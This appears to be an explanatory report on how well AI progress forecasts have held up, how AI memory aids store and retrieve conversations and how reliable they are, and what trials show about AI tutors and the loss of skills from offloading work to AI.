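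In the same group, 22 percent said that AI had already reached general intelligence, meaning that it matched a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and another 44 percent expected it to within five years. Yet 52 percent thought this required a fundamental breakthrough. With only 103 respondents, the percentages could easily be off by ten points, and a survey from a news site probably attracts people with strong views.

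### Marking the forecasters

Short-range forecasts allow a fairer test because they can be checked soon after they are made. Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one large miss, on the hacking test Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies not to report high scores.

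Forecasts for 2026 were much too low. Many came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. The experts took the task seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey and writing over 460,000 words of explanation in the first three, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

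Todd, a member of the panel, scored its forecasts and his own. He had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters did. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks that take people three hours, with an 80 percent success rate, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

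Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Todd had a stake in the outcome because he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but most of the numbers are easy to check.

Part of the error comes from misreading test scores. If AI improves steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. A forecaster who sees the first rise and keeps expecting gains of two points will greatly underestimate later scores.

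Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People who underestimated the technology were therefore still right about its early economic effects, which is a reason not to assume that the world will be transformed as soon as powerful AI arrives.

### The 2027 forecasts

The AI Futures Project became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent within a year. The group has since published revisions that moved the dates both earlier and later. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

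Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The sharpest change followed METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's estimate as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, five months ahead of the original scenario. On November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's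 best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They used several methods, which gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
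| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw on much the same few months of evidence. Much of it comes from Anthropic, and METR's estimate of the speed-up there is very uncertain. In addition, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave a probability below 4 percent in August to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Keeping only the runs that got this right means relying on a model that had just been badly wrong, and the group reached no firm conclusion about why.

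Sentinel, a forecasting group, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, *'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. These forecasters mostly read the same report and one another's work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world in which most people still think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

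### The sceptics' record

Some confident sceptics have done as badly as the early enthusiasts. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthrough in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. When the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that this confirmed people had built their plans around a fantasy. The group has since moved the dates earlier again. Its new forecast could also fail, but the postponement was not good evidence that the event would not happen.

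The sceptical arguments that have lasted are narrower. Naam compares forecasts with records of AI's work inside companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, AI could keep beating forecasts on tests but take over real research later than forecast. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit costs more than the last. In the same article, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research is much like mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years.

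In 2007, Vinge gave a talk on how his forecast could be wrong, titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* The main way he thought it could fail was that software would never catch up with hardware, and large programs would keep failing because of their complexity, however fast machines became. In that case, people might still have a long and prosperous future, or a series of disasters and recoveries. AI systems now write much of the software at the companies that build them, so this reason for doubt is much weaker.

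## How can AI extend a person's memory from outside the brain?

An AI memory aid records part of what a person hears, sees or writes, searches the record when the person needs something from it, and replies in a sentence or two. In small, short trials, such aids have helped people find things at home and feel surer of what they remembered. They have also given wrong answers often enough that users need a way to check the answers.

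### Amplifying intellect before Vinge

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed amplifying intelligence in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control systems published 37 years before Vinge's paper. He argued that solving a problem amounts to selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones, and that machines can amplify selection. For example, someone who corrects the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day makes 36,500 choices a year between raising and lowering it. If building a thermostat takes the equivalent of 1,000 such choices, the builder gets about 36 times as many correct choices in a year as they put in.

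Ashby admitted that a designer would see no real amplification here, just as there is none in a crane, which lifts a locomotive using power from coal or oil. But the gain is still real to the person at the controls. The user of a memory aid likewise remembers no more than before but can answer questions they could not have answered alone.

In 1957 the American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of the time he counted as thinking went on preparing to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He had studied only himself, but he worried that other people might spend their time in much the same way. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a closer partnership in which people would set goals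 and judge results while computers did the clerical work in between.

Licklider expected machines to outdo the brain at most tasks eventually, but he thought this partnership between people and computers would produce the main intellectual advances until then. He wrote that this period might last 15 years, or "10 or 500".

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, planned the most practical version of this idea. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) aimed to help people understand complex situations and solve problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. He reasoned that better tools for handling information would help people develop still better tools, creating a self-improvement loop that includes people. By the mid-1960s, his laboratory ran on software it had built for itself.

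### From a conversation to a stored memory

Engineers have built wearable memory aids since the 1990s. *AR Secretary Agent* (2025), a paper on a memory aid in glasses, describes a 2004 system that recorded audio its wearer could search by keyword. But keyword search requires people to remember which words somebody used. Language models let them ask in their own words.

REMORA (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), a research system that runs on an ordinary phone or web browser, illustrates how current aids work. The phone records a conversation with the speakers' consent. Software turns the speech into text, works out who said what, and cuts the transcript into short passages. A language model then picks out passages that somebody might need later, such as tasks, appointments, instructions and where people put things, and discards greetings and small talk. For each passage it keeps, the system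 stores the original words, a summary, the speaker, the time and a link back to the transcript.

AI can also use cameras to help people remember. MemPal, a system for older people, uses a camera worn around the neck. A model that can interpret images writes a description of what the wearer is doing, such as putting a ring on a jewellery box, and other software records which room they are in. If the wearer later asks where the ring is, a voice in a headset tells them which room they left it in and what was nearby.

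To make the memories searchable, a model converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way. The usual measure of how well a question q matches a memory m is cosine similarity:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

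Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none has an obvious meaning. This simplified example uses only three, one each for health, errands and household objects. The table compares three memories with two questions.

| Stored memory | Embedding | "When do I take my tablets?" (3, 1, 0) | "What did we decide about the lease?" (1, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor said one blue pill every eight hours | (4, 1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.67 |
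| Sara wants eggs and bread | (0, 4, 1) | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| The passport is in the kitchen drawer | (0, 1, 4) | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The similarity score for the tablets and the pill is (3×4 + 1×1 + 0×1) / (√10 × √18), or about 0.97. The search finds the right memory even though "tablets" and "pill" are different words. But a search for a lease, which nobody ever discussed, still returns the passport as the best match, with a high score.

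### From a stored memory to an answer

Searching memories by similarity of meaning works poorly for some questions. Rare names, such as a brand of medicine, often get unhelpful embeddings, and "What did she say yesterday?" has almost no topic to match. Licklider had already asked for computer memory that people could search both by name and by pattern. REMORA ranks memories separately by similarity of meaning, matching words, links between people and things, and closeness in time or place. A memory's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over every ranking in which it appears.

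Jawaid and colleagues expect a memory that only one method ranks highly to survive this merger, but memories ranked much lower can outscore it. A memory at the top of one list scores 1/61, or 0.0164, while a memory in 61st place on two lists scores 2/121, or 0.0165. When only word matching can find the name of a medicine, dozens of mediocre matches could push the right memory down. The best total is also never below 0.0164, however poor the matches, so it can't show that the answer is missing.

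The last step therefore depends on a language model, which receives the top-ranked memories with an instruction to answer only from them or report that the information isn't there. A further pass shortens the answer, which the user sees with a link to the original conversation.

An aid can also offer reminders unprompted, but this is riskier because a useless reminder interrupts the person. REMORA offers a reminder only if it can infer a question from the conversation, finds a relevant memory, and would not repeat something or say another person's information aloud.

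### Records and recollections

A stored transcript stays the same until somebody edits it, whereas a person remembering an event partly rebuilds it using what they have learned since. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car crash and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later, 32 percent of those who had heard "smashed" and 14 percent of those who had heard "hit" remembered broken glass, though the film showed none.

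Forgetting can be useful because it helps a driver recall today's parking space before last week's. A system that keeps everything has to rank its memories to get the same effect. Some designs for AI agents give extra weight to recent and important memories, and one lets memories fade on a schedule modelled on human forgetting.

People also remember events together with where they were, who was there and what came before, but much of this context is missing from a transcript. Jawaid and colleagues wrote 250 test questions about 25 conversations. Questions that depended on time shared, on average, under 3 percent of their meaningful words with the passage that answered them, compared with about 20 percent for questions about exact names. At first, searching by similarity of meaning still ranked the right passage in the top three for 24 of the 36 time questions, because a short conversation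 offers few alternatives, so the researchers had to add decoy passages. Years of recorded speech would contain many such passages, so tests on short recordings probably overstate how well these systems would work in daily life.

### What happened when people used them

Memoro, an early wearable device that uses a language model, speaks its answers through a headset. In *Memoro*, Zulfikar, Chan and Maes (2024) played 20 young adults two-minute introductions to fictional people, containing more details than anyone could easily remember, and then talked with them about those people. Participants rated their confidence in their recall at 43 out of 100 without the device and 80 when they could ask it questions. The study did not score how much they actually recalled. Participants felt they behaved less naturally in conversation when using the device.

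When participants asked Memoro a question aloud, 6.7 percent of its answers were wrong, not counting speech-recognition errors. When they only pressed a button and the system had to infer the question, 23.5 percent were wrong. One participant was trying to remember the surname of an author called Ursula, but the system looked up a fictional person's hobbies.

Maniar and colleagues (2025), in *MemPal*, tested a system that gives spoken directions to objects around the house. They visited 15 people aged 62 to 96 at home, three of whom had mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking ability that still allows independent living. Participants put 20 objects around the house, half of them hidden, and began looking for them 40 minutes later, with three minutes for each object. They found 81 percent of the objects without help and 97 percent with MemPal's directions, and they searched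 fewer rooms when they had the directions.

The 97 percent counts only the searches in which MemPal gave a correct answer, and 28 percent of its answers were wrong. When Maniar and colleagues included the searches with wrong answers, the difference in objects found just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), although people still searched fewer rooms. This smaller result better reflects how much the prototype would help its owner. The test was also fairly easy, since people had hidden the objects themselves less than an hour earlier.

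Some devices use cues to try to strengthen a person's own memory. *Memento* (2025) describes a system that uses wearable sensors to detect changes in a person's mental state and then cues them about what they are seeing. After a navigation task, participants recalled 67 percent of the cued objects and 38 percent of the others, but cues made no difference in New York City, the most demanding setting. Participants might have remembered some of the cued objects better anyway, because the sensors pick out moments when people are paying attention. Comparing whole groups gives stronger evidence, and *Memento* reports that people with cues recalled routes about 20 to 23 percent better.

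In a longer study, *Pixel Memories* (2025), eleven people used an automatic recording system for a month and received daily time-lapse summaries. Their memory neither improved significantly nor got worse, and they overestimated how accurate it was. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest gain.

There is less evidence about people with serious memory problems, who might benefit most. In REMORA's pilot, ten people who reported memory difficulties held a short scripted conversation and later asked the system about it. Direct questions usually retrieved the right memory, and short answers were easier to use, but the pilot had no comparison group. Jawaid and colleagues have built tests for retrieval, invented answers and correct refusals but have not yet reported results.

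*Remindful* (2026) tested reminders with two people with dementia and their family caregivers. One household received 144 reminders in four weeks (about five a day), and the other received 979 in eight weeks (about seventeen a day). A study of two households can show that families are able to live with such a system for weeks, but not whether the reminders prevent missed meals or medicines.

### Wrong words and false memories

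A memory aid can introduce errors when it transcribes speech, before anyone asks it a question. In tests of REMORA's speech recognition, 5.7 percent of words were wrong for clear recordings of people reading aloud and 10.6 percent with loud background noise. A slight echo, typical of an ordinary room, reduced accuracy about as much as moderate noise. Nearly all the mistakes were wrong words rather than missing ones. Wrong words are harder to notice than gaps, because a sentence with the wrong dose or day looks normal. A link to the transcript doesn't help readers catch these errors. They would need the original audio, and keeping it makes the privacy problem worse.

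Camera-based systems also make mistakes. *Memento* (2026) tested glasses that offer reminders based on what the wearer is looking at, and that share their name with another study's system. The glasses misidentified one participant's square grocery bag as luggage and suggested a travel time. That mistake was harmless because the wearer could see the bag. But someone who asks what their doctor told them last month can check the answer only against the memory they already distrust.

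Wrong output can also change what the person remembers. In a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. Those questioned by a language-model chatbot formed 1.7 times as many false memories as those who answered a written survey, and more than three times as many as a control group. The false memories were still there a week later. The experiment suggests that people are more easily misled in a conversation than by a written survey, and most new memory aids answer in conversation. Because the researchers misled people on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary memory aid would plant a false memory.

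People may also lose track of which ideas were their own. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on a display for people in conversation, cites work by Tim Zindulka and colleagues whose title states that users "misremember what they created with AI or without".

### Products, and the people they record

Companies have built memory into products that people already use. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations. That month Microsoft also released Recall, which saves an image of the computer's screen every few seconds so the user can search the images in ordinary words. Microsoft had postponed Recall for almost a year after security researchers found that other software could read the stored record. Personal agents that manage email and calendars collect a similar record as they work.

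Jawaid and colleagues distinguish an agent's memory, which exists to make the agent work better, from a person's memory aid, whose owner must be able to read, correct and delete what it holds. An early version of REMORA spread each memory over three databases, so if a deletion failed in one of them, the system could still find the memory. The researchers moved everything into one database so that all traces of a memory are deleted together.

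The people around the user have less control. In REMORA's survey of 50 people, 46 were at least slightly worried about a system that stores conversations, though 32 answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked whether they would accept one that listened with consent. The survey asked people about a device they might own, and a guest or colleague might answer differently about somebody else's. Some places, including California, require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. A visible recording light helps, but a person with dementia may not remember what the light means or that they agreed to be recorded.

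### Otto's notebook

If people come to depend on such a record, it may become part of their minds. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, and that the notebook is therefore part of his mind.

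This doesn't apply to everything a person could look up. Otto consults the notebook regularly, can reach it easily and trusts what it says without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition was needed.

Clark went further in *Natural Born Cyborgs* (2001), an essay on the website Edge. He argued that someone who multiplies 667 by 999 on paper solves the problem with brain, pen and paper together, and that tools that adapt to their users would make the line between tool and mind harder to draw.

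The main objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who argue that a thing can affect a mind constantly without being part of it. On this view, Otto reads his notebook, but it is not part of his memory. Robert Rupert, another critic, adds that notebooks don't behave like human memory. For example, they don't rebuild the past or fade with disuse. Defenders reply that what matters is how the information guides action. Whether that is enough depends on how similar to human memory something must be to count as memory, which trials of memory aids won't settle.

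An aid run by a company can meet the condition of easy access. MemPal answered in about two seconds on average. Constant availability is less certain, because the company can raise the price, change the terms or close. In February 2025 the start-up Humane sold most of its business to HP, then shut down the service behind its wearable AI assistant and deleted its customers' data. If Clark and Chalmers are right, a company that deleted the data of someone in Otto's position would destroy some of his beliefs.

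The condition of trust is harder to satisfy. Otto believes his notebook without checking, and he wrote it himself. A device that records all day stores remarks that its owner never noticed, let alone accepted, and a language model rewords them before the owner hears them. At the error rates in the trials, a sensible user would check any answer that mattered, which is why REMORA links each answer to its source. Users who check are treating the device's answers as evidence about the past rather than as memories. If they stopped, they would be relying on it more as Otto relies on his notebook, but they would have no protection against wrong answers.

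## Do people who think with AI do better, and do they keep their own skills?

People generally do better work while they can use AI. Whether they can do more on their own afterwards depends on how they used it, and some end up able to do less. Many studies seem to disagree because some tested people while they were using AI and others tested them afterwards without it.

### With the tool and without it

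*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in Turkey that measured how the same students performed with AI and without it. Nearly a thousand high school students had several sessions of mathematics practice, and their classes were randomly assigned to three groups. One group used only their notes and textbooks. Another could also use a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third could use a "tutor" version that gave hints instead of answers, and for which teachers had supplied correct solutions and advice on common mistakes. After each session, every student took an exam without AI.

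| | Practice score, compared with notes only | Exam score, compared with notes only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Tutor version | 127 percent higher | About the same |

Both chatbots greatly raised practice scores. But many users of the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answers, and they did not think they had learned less than their classmates. The tutor version prevented the harm to learning, but its users scored no higher in the exam than students with only notes, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice.

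Comparing a student's homework with the same student's exam is a poor substitute for an experiment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) includes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments that allowed AI than on supervised exams that did not. As the paper acknowledges, exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

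The right measure depends on what the person will need to do. An accountant who will always have a spreadsheet loses little by forgetting long division. Forgetting algebra does more harm to a student who needs it to follow next year's physics, and people who have to notice when the AI is wrong also lose more if their own skills fade.

### Why people hand over mental work

Psychologists call handing over mental work cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as writing a shopping list or tilting your head to read a crooked sign. People offload more when they have more to remember, and when they have less confidence in their memory, even if it is good. In later experiments by Gilbert and colleagues, participants could earn money by choosing well between remembering something and setting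 a reminder. They set more reminders than would have earned them the most.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of Cognitive Offloading*, tested how offloading mental work affects memory. Participants copied patterns on a screen and could look back at the original whenever they liked. When looking back took longer, people did it less often and kept more of the pattern in their heads. They did worse at the copying, but remembered the patterns better in a surprise test afterwards.

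When people could choose how often to look back, offloading still made them remember less, even if they had been warned about the test. In a third experiment, though, people who knew about the test and had to look back constantly remembered almost as well as those who had relied on memory. Offloading therefore doesn't have to prevent learning, but people who offload have to make a deliberate effort to learn, because they skip the effort that would have taught them incidentally.

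The best-known claim of this kind is the "Google effect". In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Sparrow, Liu and Wegner had people type trivia into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be erased remembered more. In another of their experiments, people remembered which folder held a statement better than the statement itself.

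One part of the paper has failed to replicate. After hard trivia questions, participants took longer to name the colour in which words such as "Google" appeared, which Sparrow and colleagues interpreted as a sign that they were already thinking of computers. Camerer and colleagues (2018) did not find this effect when they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples. The result about saving and erasing has held up better, but Schooler and Storm (2021) found it only when participants had reason to trust the computer to save their work. These were all brief experiments with trivia that nobody needed, so they are weak evidence for the popular claim that search engines have made people's memories worse.

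### Three trials of AI tutors

AI tutors have been tested more than any other way of thinking with AI. Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Of three randomised trials reported in 2026, one found a clear gain, one a small gain and one a loss.

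Google and the education group Fab AI ran the first in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. In a randomly chosen half of the classrooms, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the teacher then led a class discussion. Gemini mostly replied with questions, and only 2 percent of its messages gave a solution outright.

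In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 SD more than the others on tests that an outside organisation wrote and scored. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Google equates this eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries, which implies that pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. Stronger pupils benefited much more. The trial's estimated gain was about 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one SD above average and about 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below.

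*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the second trial, a two-year study of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning platform Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in mathematics used the platform during their daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo was available beside every exercise and coached them without giving answers. Pupils in the comparison grades had their usual remedial teaching, which included other practice software without a conversational AI.

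Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy practice without AI. Nearly all the pupils tried the AI tutor, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

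*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes the third trial, which took place at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. The researchers randomly gave some of 30 instructors a chatbot for their courses. It ran on GPT-4o and drew its answers from course materials the instructor had selected. When sections of the same course were compared, students whose instructor had the chatbot got final grades 0.37 SD lower, or about 4 points out of 100, than students whose instructor did not. Across all 2,379 students, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 5 percent level. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

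### Why one trial found a gain and another a loss

The amount of use varied widely. Classrooms in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini because the teacher made it part of the lesson. In Maryland, only about 15 percent of students with access opened the chatbot, and around 40 percent of those used it for only one session.

This makes the Maryland loss hard to attribute to the chatbot. If 15 percent of students in the same-course comparison used it and it harmed only them, it must have lowered each user's grade by about 28 points out of 100 to bring the average down by 4. That is not credible for a tool that many of them opened once. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts the result because one would expect so little use to have no effect at all. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the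 findings held even for students who had access to the chatbot but did not use it.

According to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, has suggested that offering an official chatbot may have signalled that AI was acceptable, so that students turned to other AI tools. This is possible, but nobody measured it in a way that could confirm it. Chance is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues assigned instructors, not students, to the two groups, and instructors decide how grades are earned. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could shift the result considerably, even though the researchers compared sections of the same course.

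About 74 percent of students' requests to the chatbot were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work. Only two instructors had the chatbot in its tutoring mode at the end of the term. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether chatbot tutoring helps or harms students.

Pupils without AI also had different support in the two places. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, so almost any well-organised extra help might raise scores there. The Gemini classrooms also had devices, pair work and lessons planned around the software, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the AI. In Tennessee the comparison pupils already had small groups and practice software, so there was less to improve.

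Another large university trial found the opposite of Maryland's result, so a difference between schoolchildren and undergraduates can't be the main explanation. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science and technology classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own students, with technical support from the researchers, and scores on mostly supervised exams rose by 0.32 SD. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Maryland's lead researcher also worked on a middle school trial in which a little practice with an AI tutor may have helped struggling pupils.

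Smaller trials mostly favour AI tutors, but they have weaknesses too. At Harvard, 194 physics students each took one lesson from a custom-built tutor and one in a well-run active class. Their median test scores were 4.5 after the tutor and 3.5 after the class, and they spent less time with the tutor, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*. But they took the test straight after the lesson, when almost any clear explanation is still fresh. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils who revised science with an AI tutor beat the comparison group by 0.33 SD, but 31 percent of the pupils never took the final test. More pupils dropped out of the comparison group, and nobody knows whether the weaker or the stronger ones left.

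### Programmers, doctors and a much-quoted brain study

A different question for working adults is whether they learn or keep the skills for tasks that AI can do for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the required code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

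The AI users averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the others averaged 67 percent. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance, so on average they learned less and saved little time. Those who had the AI write all the code scored below 40 percent, while those who asked for explanations, or asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, scored 65 percent or more. However, the programmers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

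There is less evidence on whether people lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the system arrived and 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the comparison covers only the three months on either side of the change, so any loss of skill was quick. But the study was not randomised. The two periods involved different patients, and doctors may have sent the harder or easier cases to be examined with AI.

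The study that attracted the most attention is weaker than either. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp, to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays over three sessions. The participants were split into three groups, which used ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Signals from different parts of the brain were least strongly linked in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

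Weaker links during a task are what one would expect from people doing less of it, and they do not indicate lasting harm, although many news reports took them to mean that ChatGPT damages the brain. The study came closest to testing lasting effects in a fourth session, when former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and showed weaker links than people who had written unaided before. Only 18 people came back for it, nine switching from ChatGPT to unaided writing and nine switching the other way. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided in the laboratory for the first time, while the comparison group had practised it, which could account for the difference. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the study's small sample, its statistical treatment of the EEG data and inconsistencies in its reporting. The finding about quotations is easier to believe because it agrees with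 the older experiments on offloading.

### More code, not many more programs

Studies of people at work nearly always measure what they produce with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality held up.

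But the firm had set a target of doubling output, which developers can meet by splitting the same work into smaller changes. A stable rate of reversals is also less reassuring if reviewers can't keep up, as the title implies, because flaws that nobody notices don't lead to reversals.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. As in AI research, the overall gain is limited by steps that faster coding doesn't shorten, such as deciding what to build and getting other people's agreement. If coding and these other steps happen one after another, and only coding speeds up, by the full 2.8 times, a 30 percent rise in releases implies that coding used to take a little over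 a third of the total time.

Flat downloads are harder to explain this way. Few people may have wanted the extra programs, or users may have limited attention to divide among them all. Either way, a worker can be much more productive by one measure without customers getting much more. Neither study tested whether the developers could still program as well without AI.

### Designs that seem to protect learning

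The tutoring experiments show most clearly that learners have to do the thinking a lesson is meant to teach. Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025) quotes Greg Kestin, who built the Harvard tutor, as saying that students with unrestricted ChatGPT often do worse on tests because "they're using the AI to think for them". A tutor that withholds answers removes the easiest way to avoid the work, but the results from Turkey and Tennessee show that this isn't enough, since pupils can ignore the tutor or give it one-word answers.

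Telling people how to use AI may help them learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment with 95 undergraduates who were new to construction engineering. On a test without AI, those who had studied with an AI assistant and a structured way of prompting it scored 0.86 standard deviations (SD) higher than those who had only lecture slides. Students who had the same assistant without the guidance scored 0.09 SD higher than the lecture-slide group. With 95 students split among three groups, the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is large.

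Another approach is to let software decide what the learner should practise. About 800 Taiwanese high school students learned programming with the same AI tutor, which did not give away answers. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, while a separate algorithm adjusted the difficulty for the other half based on their performance. The second group did better on the final exam, according to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*. With this approach, students don't have to know what to ask, which Khan Academy's leaders have also said is difficult for their users. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default beside each exercise.

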